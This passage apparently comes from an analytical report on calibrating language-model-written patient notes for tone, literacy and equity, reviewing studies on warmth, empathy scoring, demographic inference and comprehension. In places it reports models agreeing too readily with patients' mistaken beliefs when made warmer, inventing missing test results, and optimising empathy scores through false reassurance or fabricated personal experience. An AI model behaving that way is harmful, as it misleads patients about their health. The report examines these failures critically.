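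If 10% of answers to each age group contain an error, and extra warmth toward older patients adds the 8.6 percentage points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on medical questions, older patients would get errors in 18.6% of their answers. That is 86 more wrong answers per thousand than younger patients would get. This is close to a worst case, since the 8.6 points come from training earlier models to be warmer, and a prompt would probably add fewer errors. Even a quarter of the effect would give older patients about 21 more wrong answers per thousand.

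The kind of error matters too. A patient who writes "I feel fine, so I don't think 8.1% is anything to worry about" needs a model that will disagree. If the model has become warmer only with older patients, it will agree more readily with them than with younger ones. The older patients may well be pleased, as in Barone and colleagues' ratings, so complaints won't reveal the problem.

Using one warm setting for everyone avoids singling out a group but doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose that 40% of one group's messages express sadness and 10% of another's. With the average effects from the *Nature* paper, warmth would add

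The error is about 9.2 points for the first group (0.4 × 11.9 + 0.6 × 7.43) and about 7.9 points for the other (0.1 × 11.9 + 0.9 × 7.43).

The difference of 1.3 points would come entirely from how the two groups write. A model that is already warmer to some patients may also be less accurate for them. Yao and colleagues found more affective empathy in speeches to less educated patients, and an earlier audit found lower accuracy for less educated users. The two studies used different tasks, and nobody has tested whether their findings are connected.

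Settling the medical content before adjusting the tone is safer. A clinician or a first prompt produces the facts, a second step adds warmth, and a check like Luo and colleagues' tests whether anything was lost or added. The hospital should report recall and precision for each patient group alongside the empathy scores. It should also test the model on some messages that contain a false belief and count how often the model corrects it for each group.

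### Whether empathy scores should be equal

Equal average scores are the wrong target if patients are in different situations. Someone with pancreatic cancer should probably get more sympathy than someone with slightly raised cholesterol, and if one age group has more cancer, its average score should be higher. A better target compares like with like. If *E* is the empathy score, *G* the patient's group and *S* the situation, meaning the diagnosis, its urgency and whatever the patient has said about their feelings, then the hospital wants

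average *E* given *S* = *s* and *G* = *a* to equal average *E* given *S* = *s* and *G* = *b*, within a tolerance, for every situation *s*.

By this standard, an 80-year-old with pancreatic cancer should get as much warmth as a 50-year-old with the same prognosis, unless one of them has asked for just the facts.

People also differ in the kind of empathy they want. BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *The Pursuit of Empathy*, had 116 US adults rate replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Older raters valued replies that acknowledged the person's distress as understandable, and those with graduate degrees preferred more nuanced replies, while gender made little difference. But ratings varied widely from one person to the next, so a rule for each group would not suit many of the patients in it. The raters were also judging replies to somebody else, and may have wanted something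 different for themselves. What a patient writes in the message is better evidence of what they want than their age, and a chatbot can also ask what they prefer.

A high empathy score isn't always a good sign. On the scale that Gabriel and colleagues used, "Everything will be fine" earns partial credit for emotional reaction, although it would be reckless to tell many patients that. A reply can earn full credit for interpretation by describing the writer's own similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks too. A model would have to invent that experience, and in a portal message it would be inventing it about the clinician who signs the message. Training or prompting a model to maximize its score would encourage both kinds of reply.

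Model judges also disagree too much about empathy for a hospital to require equal scores to a tenth of a point. Hospitals should instead set a range that excludes curt and gushing notes, and add requirements that people can check. A note should acknowledge any worry the patient has mentioned. It shouldn't tell patients what they feel when they haven't said, or promise that things will be fine. Urgent instructions must be as blunt for an eighty-year-old as for anyone else. For the note about an HbA1c of 8.1%, "I know this may not be the result you hoped for" is probably warm enough, as long as the next sentence explains what to do about it.

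## Choosing what the model is told about the patient

A hospital that wants its notes to suit each patient needs some information about that patient. It can let the model pick up cues from the patient's wording, pass on demographic fields from the record, give the patient a short literacy screen, or ask what the patient wants to know. Any of these methods can produce wrong information, but the consequences differ.

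| Source | If it is wrong | What it reveals | Can the patient correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message | The answer is too thin or too technical, and the patient doesn't know why | Hints about schooling, race or first language that the patient didn't mean to give | Hardly, because the guess is hidden |
| Demographic fields | The answer fits a stereotype or an old entry | Race, income or education, relevant or not | Only by getting the record changed |
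| Literacy screen | One label follows the patient to every topic | Trouble with reading, which may embarrass | By answering again, if staff share the result |
| Stated needs | The answer misses something the patient didn't know to ask | What the patient chooses to say | Yes, in the next message |

### Guesses from wording

A model can still infer a patient's characteristics when the profile is left out of the prompt. According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), language models infer users' characteristics from implicit cues without being asked, and keep them in their internal representations, the numbers they compute while processing text. In Gabriel and colleagues' study of mental health posts, GPT-4 inferred some posters' race from hints such as a mention of braids. In *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng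 (2025) had models guess a speaker's race from transcripts of role-played talks with a neighbor or a landlord. GPT-4 was right 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Llama 3 was right about 60% of the time, and in one case cited the speaker's informal tone and short sentences as signs of being African American. Claude 3 declined to guess, but that doesn't show its other answers were free of the same assumption.

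For patient notes, the model's guess about the patient's expertise probably matters most. *MIRA* suggests that models may take plain wording as a sign of low expertise and then simplify the medical content as well as the language. *DischargeSim* (2025), which simulates conversations with patients leaving the hospital, found that most models responded better to patients with high health literacy. The gap was in delivery, strategy and human-centered communication, while factuality and completeness held steady. It also tended to be wider in larger models (correlation of 0.80, *p* = 0.053), so a hospital shouldn't count on a larger model to close it.

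Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a model's guess about the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and can shift that guess toward another group. A hospital that rents its model from a vendor usually can't do this. It can have the model end a short answer with "I've kept this brief. Would you like more detail?", so the patient can at least correct the assumption that they wanted a short answer.

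### Clinicians' guesses

A doctor who has met the patient may not be a better source, though many clinicians trust their own judgment. *Health Literacy Perceptions and Knowledge in Pediatric Continuity Practices* (Griffeth, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 402 pediatric clinicians and found that 76% of trainees and 53% of senior staff believed they could correctly identify people with low health literacy.

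Clinicians' estimates of patients' health literacy are often inaccurate. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt (2020), in *The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy*, reviewed seven studies that compared these estimates with patients' test scores or self-ratings, and six found substantial disagreement. Clinicians overestimated literacy in 22% to 58% of patients and underestimated it in 5% to 29%, though the studies didn't all calculate these shares in the same way.

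Simple agreement can make clinicians look better than they are. In a Belgian study in the review, their estimate matched the patient's category in about six cases out of ten. But a little over 60% of patients had adequate literacy, and clinicians put 90% in that category. If we treat everyone else as one group, estimates handed out at random would have matched in about

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

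of cases. Kappa was 0.033, barely above chance. The best result in the review was 0.43.

A small London study shows the same thing more starkly. In *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals' Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients*, Allen, Ghoora and colleagues (2024) collected 36 estimates for 31 patients at a weight-loss surgery clinic. Clinicians judged literacy correctly 61.1% of the time. Calling every patient functionally literate would have been more accurate, since 80.6% of them were. Clinicians judged numeracy, the ability to use numbers about health, correctly 13.9% of the time and mostly guessed too high. Only six of the 31 patients could work out the carbohydrates from a food label. A fluent reader may still not know what to do with a result like 8.1%.

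The direction of the errors isn't consistent. In the London study, most wrong literacy estimates were too low. *A cross-sectional analysis of health literacy* found that family doctors rated patients below the patients' own rating in 39.0% of cases and above it in 22.9%. The low ratings were more pronounced for older patients and those with several chronic diseases. Some of those patients may have overrated themselves, but a hospital still couldn't fix its doctors' estimates by moving them all down a level.

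Errors can also vary with the patient's race. Kelly and Haidet (2007), in *Physician overestimation of patient literacy*, compared 12 doctors' estimates with the tested literacy of 100 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston. The doctors overestimated literacy for 54% of African American patients and 11% of White patients, although tested literacy did not differ significantly by race. A model that tailored its notes to these estimates would send too many African American patients text they couldn't follow. Clinicians can also underestimate patients. One clinician in Griffeth et al.'s survey described colleagues whose racist preconceptions led them to "dumb down" information until they were in effect withholding it.

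Hospitals also can't easily infer a patient's health literacy from clinicians' notes. In *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information*, Bittner, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) note that records seldom have a structured field for it, so they had two people label 589 notes as showing low, normal or high literacy, or nothing relevant. The labelers' agreement score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.51 against the final labels. A stronger model might not help much, because the difficulty comes from remarks like "patient understands plan", which may describe what the patient understood or may just be a phrase the clinician types out of habit.

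### Fields from the record

Patient records already include demographic fields. Zhou and colleagues tested whether supplying age, race and gender helps GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Llama 3 model with tasks such as predicting from a hospital note whether a patient would die within a year or return within 90 days. The information helped in some cases and hurt in others.

| Task and model | Accuracy without demographics | Accuracy with them | Racial gap without | Racial gap with |
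|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, GPT-4 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Death, Claude 3 | 72.6% | 50.8% | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Death, Llama 3 | 73.0% | 72.2% | 8.3 | 17.6 |
| Readmission, GPT-4 | 55.3% | 56.8% | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Readmission, Claude 3 | 52.9% | 57.6% | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Readmission, Llama 3 | 53.3% | 55.3% | 9.3 | 26.7 |

The racial gap is how many percentage points less often the model predicted a good outcome for African American patients than for White patients. Claude's gap in predicting deaths nearly halved, but its accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss. With 500 test cases per task, some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The models are also old, and the study tested only their predictions, not how they would write to patients. Still, it shows that a hospital can't assume extra demographic detail will make a model either more accurate or fairer, so it has to test its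 own model with and without it.

A hospital might instead leave out the demographic fields and add a sentence asking the model to keep equity in mind. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, found that such a sentence can lead models to mention demographics they weren't given. They gave 47 models 500 questions from each of four medical tests, with and without the sentence. Adding it raised the share of answers that mentioned a demographic attribute not in the question from 0.7% to 33.1%. An instruction of similar length about careful reasoning had far less effect. With the equity sentence, the share averaged 49% among the four leading commercial models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

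Most of these additions were harmless, since 91% were general statements about populations. Only 0.71% of answers attached an invented attribute to the patient. In 2.4% of answers, the judge models attributed a changed choice to the equity sentence, and the new choice was nearly always wrong. In one case, Claude correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in a 40-year-old woman without the sentence. With it, Claude weighed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women, whom the question never mentioned, and chose Hashimoto's disease. But overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either the sentence helped on some other questions, or the judges blamed it for mistakes the models would have made anyway. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording, so a hospital that wants equal treatment would do better to specify what every answer must contain.

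Medical fields in the record are more useful than demographic ones. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified records. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a basic summary of demographics, conditions and medicines, or with full clinical notes averaging over 10,000 words. Clinicians rated the helpfulness of answers to a sample of 95 questions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average ratings were 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

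The raters could see the record, so they were bound to find a generic answer disappointing. But some of the gain is clearly real. A woman who asks what a fast heartbeat means may not think to mention her weight loss and fatigue, and the model could connect these symptoms to her heartbeat only if it had her record. The study doesn't separate the effect of demographics from the effect of conditions and medicines, but the examples that clinicians praised mostly concern medical history.

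The summary did about as well as the full notes and caused fewer errors about timing. An automated rater flagged problems such as treating a discontinued medicine as current in 2.79% of answers with the summary and 5.74% with the full notes. But when asked about a mammogram whose results weren't in the summary, the model invented them. It could also rely too heavily on the record. When someone asked how to treat red skin, it considered only causes that matched the patient's known conditions and did not tell them to see a doctor for a diagnosis.

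A patient can catch some of these errors if the answer includes the facts it is based on. "Your record lists metformin as a current medication" is easy to correct, but a patient who reads only the resulting advice may never find out that the model used an outdated medication list.

### Screening on top of plain language

Hadden and Kripalani (2019), in *Health Literacy 2.0*, propose combining universal precautions (plain language for everyone) with a screen to find people who need more help. Patients report how well they understand medical information and forms, which usually takes under a minute. By 2019, two US health systems had recorded answers from more than 615,000 patients.

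Hadden and Kripalani base their argument for screening on limited staff time. Only 29% of patients in a 2017 analysis reported that anyone had asked them to explain instructions back. If a clinic can't do this with everyone, it can use the screen to decide who gets a longer talk with a nurse or pharmacist. Critics worry that screening will shame patients and that clinics will act on a weak predictor. Hadden and Kripalani reply that the embarrassment came from screens that felt like tests, and that in several studies about 90% of patients thought it useful for staff to know about their difficulties. There is less evidence that screening benefits patients. In one study of people with diabetes, doctors who saw the results were more likely to use recommended communication strategies, but the patients' confidence in managing their illness did not improve.

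The argument is weaker for text that a model writes. A model can write plainly for a thousand patients as easily as for ten, so the hospital has no need to ration plain wording. Putting a score in the prompt might also lead the model to cut content, as plain wording did in *MIRA*, and a single score wouldn't reflect how much familiarity varies by topic. There is still reason to keep the score, since the hospital can use it to decide whom to phone after sending a note.

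### Letting readers ask

ReLay, a May 2026 study by Chan and colleagues, is the most direct test of stated needs. It compared three expert-written summaries of medical research with three that a model wrote from each reader's questions to a chatbot. The 50 lay readers took a select-all-that-apply test after each summary.

Readers averaged 9.83 out of 12 with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the personalized summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

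The prompt for the personalized summaries, printed in the paper's appendix, has a serious problem. It contained the comprehension questions and instructions to make every correct answer deducible and to avoid statements that would support wrong ones. The experts wrote their summaries without this help. The questions were supposed to be answerable from the expert-written summaries too, but a text written with the test in view has an advantage. That advantage may account for some of the 0.80 points, and conceivably all of them.

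Several other things changed along with the personalization. The personalized summaries were shorter (285 words on average, against 398), a model wrote them, and their readers had just discussed the research. A fairer comparison would add an unpersonalized summary of the same length, written by the same model without access to the questions, and have some readers chat before reading it.

Readers also always saw the expert-written set first, because Chan and colleagues feared that skills learned from talking to a chatbot would carry over to later reading. Scores rose by 0.70 at the switch between sets and not steadily beforehand, so practice probably explains little of the rise. But anything else that changed at the switch could have produced the same rise, and ruling that out would require giving half the readers the sets in reverse order.

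Dropout limits whom the result applies to. Of 128 eligible people, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last. The study compares each reader with themselves, so dropout can't make one group look better than another. But 18 people who had read all three expert-written summaries never completed the chatbot stage. Some of them may have disliked having to think of questions, and some hospital patients would too.

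Readers rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine scales, including how well they explained unfamiliar ideas and how tailored they felt. But these ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension (no correlation was stronger than 0.08 in either direction). A hospital therefore couldn't use patient satisfaction to judge whether tailoring helped patients understand their notes.

Chan and colleagues also checked who gained most. Education, health literacy, topic familiarity, age and sex did not predict the gain, and none of 108 correlations between background variables and outcomes held up after correction for multiple tests. With 50 readers, though, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting only correlations of at least about

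tanh(2.80 ÷ √47) ≈ 0.39,

so weaker relationships could easily have gone unnoticed. The readers were also fairly health-literate, and all of them answered the numeracy question correctly. For patients like these, the study gives no grounds for using a profile to decide who should be offered questions. It says little about people who struggle to read.

Stated needs can mislead, as the readers whose scores fell show. One asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, then missed questions about whether the treatments worked and what harm they did. Another asked about programs in childcare settings, and the chatbot described what such programs usually include. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or activity, but the reader chose the opposite answers.

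### Profiles, stories and past questions

In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries from different kinds of information about the same readers. A structured profile listed the reader's survey answers, including education, income, ethnicity, health literacy and topics of interest. For the narrative profile, GPT-5.2 turned those answers into a short first-person life story. Retrieved history instead consisted of one or two summaries the reader had studied earlier, along with the terms they had found hard or the questions they had asked. Another version used the history of readers with similar profiles. Software and model judges scored the summaries, and medical annotators checked a sample of the judgments about accuracy and bias.

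Summaries generally covered more of what readers had said they wanted when the model was given a profile of the reader rather than the reader's history. GPT-5.2 supplied 33% of the definitions, background and examples readers requested when it had no profile, 55% with a structured profile, and 51% with the reader's most similar past summary. Profiles also brought the reading level closer to that of health websites the reader had used, though readers may not have understood those websites.

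All of this reduced factuality. A judge model checked each explanation that went beyond the source against five passages from the medical literature, and scored it 1 if the passages fully supported it, 0.5 if they partly did and 0 otherwise.

| Model | No personalization | Structured profile | Narrative profile | One past summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
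| MedGemma 27B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Every kind of personalization lowered the score for every model. A low score doesn't always mean a statement is false, since five passages may not cover a correct everyday explanation. Scores fell much less for statements that restated the source. GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 with a structured profile. The extra explanation that a model adds for a particular reader is the weak point, so a hospital should check it first. Using other readers' histories could be even worse. Mistral's score for faithfulness to the source fell from 0.94 to 0.58 when it received the histories of two similar readers.

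Another problem with narrative profiles was biased framing of some group, which the judge found in 6.5% of the summaries Qwen wrote from them and in none of those it wrote from structured profiles. MedGemma's rates were 0.7% with narratives and zero with structured profiles. Mistral's rate was slightly lower with narratives (1.0%) than with structured profiles (1.5%), and the two OpenAI models had no cases with either. The evidence for this problem therefore comes mostly from Qwen, a small model. The judge is also not very reliable, since it matched the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

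Still, one plausible reason to avoid narratives is that they mix what the reader said with what a model guessed. The prompt for writing them allowed "gentle, high-level inferences" about the reader's personality, habits and attitudes, and the next model cannot tell these inferences from the reader's own statements. Chan and colleagues think structured profiles strike a better balance. Narratives did better on factuality in three of the five models, so the case for structured profiles depends more on bias, and on patients being able to read through a list and strike out whatever is wrong.

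### One result, two explanations

Suppose the chemistry teacher with the HbA1c of 8.1% has had type 2 diabetes for six years, and types on a phone, "sugar test came back 8.1 is that bad". A model that infers a reader with little schooling might answer:

"Your blood sugar has been too high. Take your medicine and cut down on sweet foods. Call the clinic to talk about it."

Every sentence is easy to read and reasonable, and the teacher learns almost nothing. The hospital could have the portal ask two questions first:

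1. Have you had this test before, and do you know what the number means?
2. What would you most like to know, or what makes your treatment hard to follow?

The teacher replies that it was 7.2 last spring, and that the metformin caused stomach trouble, so they stopped taking it in August. The draft can now say:

"Your HbA1c is 8.1%, up from 7.2%. This means your blood sugar has been higher over the past two to three months. Many people with diabetes aim for below 7%. Stopping metformin may be part of the reason. Metformin commonly causes stomach trouble, and a slow-release form is often easier to take. Please call the clinic this week to decide what to take next."

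The second note is also in plain words, but it is better because it deals with the stopped medicine. The model could not have learned about that from the teacher's spelling, and the record might still have listed the medicine as current. A clinician should see that reply before the note goes out, since the reply may change the treatment.

The other patient, who left school at sixteen, pastes a line from the lab report: "HbA1c 8.1%, above reference range, please advise." A model that relies on wording might send this patient the technical version. If the patient answers "no" to the first question, the note explains the test. If they answer "yes" out of embarrassment, the note should still explain it in one sentence, because every version should include the result, its meaning, the warning signs and the next step. The answers should only add to that content or change what comes first.

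The example is invented, and it favors asking the questions because the teacher happened to have something important to say. Many patients will skip the questions or answer "nothing really", and they should get the standard plain note with an offer of more detail. Two questions are fewer than the three or more that ReLay's readers asked, although the number of messages a reader sent in ReLay did not predict how much they gained.

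## Checking whether calibration helps readers and lasts

A note about an HbA1c of 8.1% can meet the hospital's targets for reading level, content and tone and still confuse the reader. Several research groups have tested how well readers understand text simplified by language models, mostly discharge letters and scan reports. A good result also has to hold when the vendor changes the model, a patient writes in another language or someone words a question differently.

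### Whether readers understand more

*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in comprehension among patients at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite five documents for a reading age of 11 or 12: an MRI report, a CT report, an operation report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. They randomly assigned 576 patients to read one document in its original or simplified version, then asked multiple-choice questions about it. Readers of the simplified versions answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for readers of the originals. For the discharge summary, the figures were 88.7% and 61.8%. The gain was smallest for the pathology report, from 51.3% to 61.2%, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067).

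These patients read about a stranger, and about a quarter dropped out before finishing the questions. The study also used only one document of each type, so the differences between types may reflect those five texts more than pathology or radiology in general. Still, a gain of 20 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain easily.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Italian. It compared an imaginary discharge letter for a patient with chronic lung disease with a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to be more accessible. In the first of two studies, 341 adults recruited through social media read one of the letters and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. The median score was 2 out of 5 with the original and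 4 with the rewritten letter. After adjustment for education, health literacy and other characteristics, the gain was 1.38 points (95% interval 1.14 to 1.61). In the second study, with 791 medical and nursing students and a longer letter, the adjusted gain was 0.92 points out of 6.

Bert and colleagues assigned people to groups by whether their age was odd or even, which is weaker than random assignment but unlikely to have biased the result much. Missing data are a bigger concern, because about a quarter of the adults never finished the comprehension questions. If everyone missing from the rewritten-letter group had scored 0 and everyone missing from the other group had scored 5, the gain would disappear. That is very unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could have inflated the gain. The people who scored the open-ended answers also knew which letter each reader had seen.

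The Turin letters also show that readability formulas can miss improvements. On Gulpease, an Italian formula on which higher scores mean easier text, the original letter for the general public scored 49.9 and the rewritten one 48.6. A hospital that checked only the reading level would have concluded that the rewrite had failed, although readers' median score had doubled. Better organization and added explanations probably account for most of the improvement.

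A trial of brain scan reports found much less improvement. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 online workers to read either a radiologist's report or ChatGPT 5.2's answer to "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Average understanding was 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified report, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. The difference was significant in a rank-based test (*p* = 0.007), but the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.36 points, so even a small gain is uncertain.

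Simplification may have had little room to help, since readers of the original already scored 80%, whereas readers of the original MRI report in Mainz scored 54%. Guidroz and colleagues also found larger gains on harder material. Simplification raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points overall but by 14.6 points for biomedical articles, and it tended to help most on the questions that readers of the originals found hardest.

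The sample in the brain scan trial is also odd, because more than 80% of the workers had at least a bachelor's degree but only 27% reached the "adequate" range on a reading test of health literacy. Some may have rushed through the survey, since it paid 25 cents.

Alarifi and colleagues also tested whether plainer reports make readers more anxious. Average anxiety was 3.24 out of 5 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original (95% interval for the difference about −0.11 to 0.13), so simplification had at most a small average effect on these readers. Across the whole sample, people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). The researchers call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that people worry more when they understand a finding but don't know whether it is harmless. Their experiment gives this explanation little support, because the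 simplified report didn't raise anxiety. People who read attentively may simply both understand more and worry more. Nobody in the trial was reading about their own brain, and patients who are might react differently.

Some trials measure only whether people feel they understand. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of digital therapeutics, software programs that treat a health condition. One experiment enrolled 500 Korean adults with at least mild insomnia, and another enrolled 500 who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Half of each group read the manufacturer's text and half read GPT-4o's simplified version. Everyone rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

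| Experiment | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | Original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Insomnia | Simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Smoking | Original | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Smoking | Simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The simplified versions produced an extra gain of 0.28 points for insomnia and 0.22 for smoking. Some of this gain may come from layout, because the simplified versions also had clearer paragraphs and emphasized key points, while the originals appeared as plain text. Even afterwards, readers on average rated their understanding below the middle of the scale.

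People's impressions of a text can also be wrong. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 scientific abstracts that already had a plain-language summary by a human writer. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions. Then 150 online workers read the summaries without knowing who had written them, rated them and answered three questions about each. The workers rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones, and readability formulas scored GPT-4's as easier, but workers answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The summaries GPT-4 wrote with instructions to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

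The results from Mainz and Turin don't contradict this, because those studies compared the model's text with documents written in the style doctors use with each other. Guo and colleagues compared it with text already written for the public. A model can improve greatly on a technical letter and still explain less well than a good human writer. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which model-written summaries matched or beat human ones on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines, but these measures don't show what readers understood. The hospital should therefore test its notes against whatever patients get now. If its nurses already write clear notes by hand, it can't expect a gain of 20 percentage points.

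### Average gains and narrower gaps

Equity depends on who gains. Suppose that readers with less schooling answer 50% of the questions about the original note correctly and graduates answer 70%. If a simplified note raises both groups by 15 points, everyone is better off and the gap is still 20 points. If it raises the first group to 60% and the graduates to 90%, the average gain is again 15 points (with equal numbers in each group), but the gap has grown to 30. To find out whether a gap has narrowed, researchers have to compare the gains:

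narrowing = gain for the group that started lower − gain for the group that started higher.

Measuring how much calibration narrows the gap between two groups of readers takes far more readers than measuring the average gain. If the groups are equally large, each group's gain is estimated from half the readers, and the difference between the two gains combines the errors of both estimates. The standard error of the narrowing is twice that of the average gain. Detecting a narrowing as large as the average gain takes four times as many readers, and detecting a narrowing half that size takes sixteen times as many.

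| Study | What the researchers recorded about readers | Could it detect a narrower gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Five medical documents, Mainz | Sex | Not by education or literacy |
| Discharge letter, Turin (general public) | Education, health literacy, first language, healthcare work and more | Yes, if the change was large |
| Brain MRI report | Education, health literacy, income and more | Only a very large change |
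| Digital therapeutics, Korea | Age and sex | Not by education or literacy |
| Texts on six subjects, Guidroz and colleagues | Education, age, sex and confidence with written English | A change of about 7 points or more |

The last two estimates of precision in the table come from published figures. In the brain scan trial, 75 readers had inadequate health literacy and 219 had adequate literacy. With these group sizes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' gains only if the difference was at least about one point out of seven, which is six times the average gain. Alarifi and colleagues don't report the effect separately by literacy level, and a null result would have been weak evidence that both groups gained equally. Guidroz and colleagues had enough readers to detect a narrowing of about 7 percentage points in the gap between two equally large education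 groups, but their main results break the gain down by subject, not education.

That leaves the Turin study as the main evidence on gaps between groups of readers. With the original letter, people who had worked or studied in healthcare had a median score of 3 and everyone else had a median of 1. With the rewritten letter, the medians were 4 and 3.5. The adjusted gain was 1.67 points for people without a healthcare background and 0.46 for those with one, so the gap narrowed by about 1.2 points. Some of the narrowing may be because people with a healthcare background started closer to the maximum score of 5.

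The rewritten letter may, however, have widened the gap between readers with more and less education. Among its readers, people with university degrees scored higher than those who had left school after middle school, while education made no clear difference among readers of the original. One explanation is that the rewrite helped graduates most. Another is that the original was so hard that nearly everyone did badly, whatever their education. A significant effect in one group and none in the other also doesn't show that the effects differ, and Bert and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference. The hospital can't conclude from this study that a simpler letter narrows the gap.

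The results for first language and health literacy are also hard to use. People whose first language wasn't Italian scored lower with the original letter and less clearly lower with the rewritten one, but the estimate is imprecise and everyone in the study had to be proficient in Italian. In the published table, the row for "sufficient" health literacy repeats the figures for self-rated health, except for the *p*-value. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves unclear how much literacy mattered.

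A trial measuring the gap between weak and strong readers should recruit enough weak readers from the start. An ordinary online sample may contain few of them, because the survey is itself a reading task. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, Han, Shi and Dai (2026) stratified their assessment of leaflets about jaw disorders by health literacy.

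Trials with real patients can leave out the same people. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two trials at a neurosurgery clinic in Dresden, with about 300 patients each. Half of the patients get a plain-language version of their own referral letter or discharge summary, checked by a person against the original, before they talk to the doctor. This is much closer to what the hospital wants to do than asking strangers about an invented letter. But the main outcome is how patients rate the conversation, and the only measure of understanding is one question about how well they think they understood. The trials also exclude patients who can't read or don't know German well enough. The results, which Hasani and colleagues expected to publish in summer 2026, could show that patients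 value the plain version, but not whether it brings weaker readers closer to stronger ones.

### When patients have to do the asking

In all of these studies, readers received a finished text, but a chatbot's user first has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they were considering. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service site.

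When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group without models had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while people did so about 43% of the time with or without a model.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their performance with the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. A larger loss came afterward, when many users who had seen a relevant condition in the chat didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly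 better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

The second loss matters most for calibration. An answer written at a sixth-grade level may be easy to read, but if it lists three possible causes without indicating which is most likely or most dangerous, the patient still has to work out the hardest part. Addressing the first loss requires a chatbot that asks about missing symptoms, and adjusting reading level or warmth can't replace those questions.

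Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and current models contain considerably more medical knowledge. But the models in the study could already identify the relevant conditions, so more knowledge may not help much. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment with models playing the users. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they found different scenarios easy. A good score with simulated patients therefore doesn't predict how the hospital's chatbot will do with real ones.

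### Rewording, longer conversations and other languages

In one case, two people sent almost the same description of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Auditors who ask each question once, in one wording, can easily miss this kind of inconsistency.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a question changes a model's conclusion when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form, such as "How effective is X for Y?", and a negative one, such as "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, or left it uncertain. When the models answered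 the same positive question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative.

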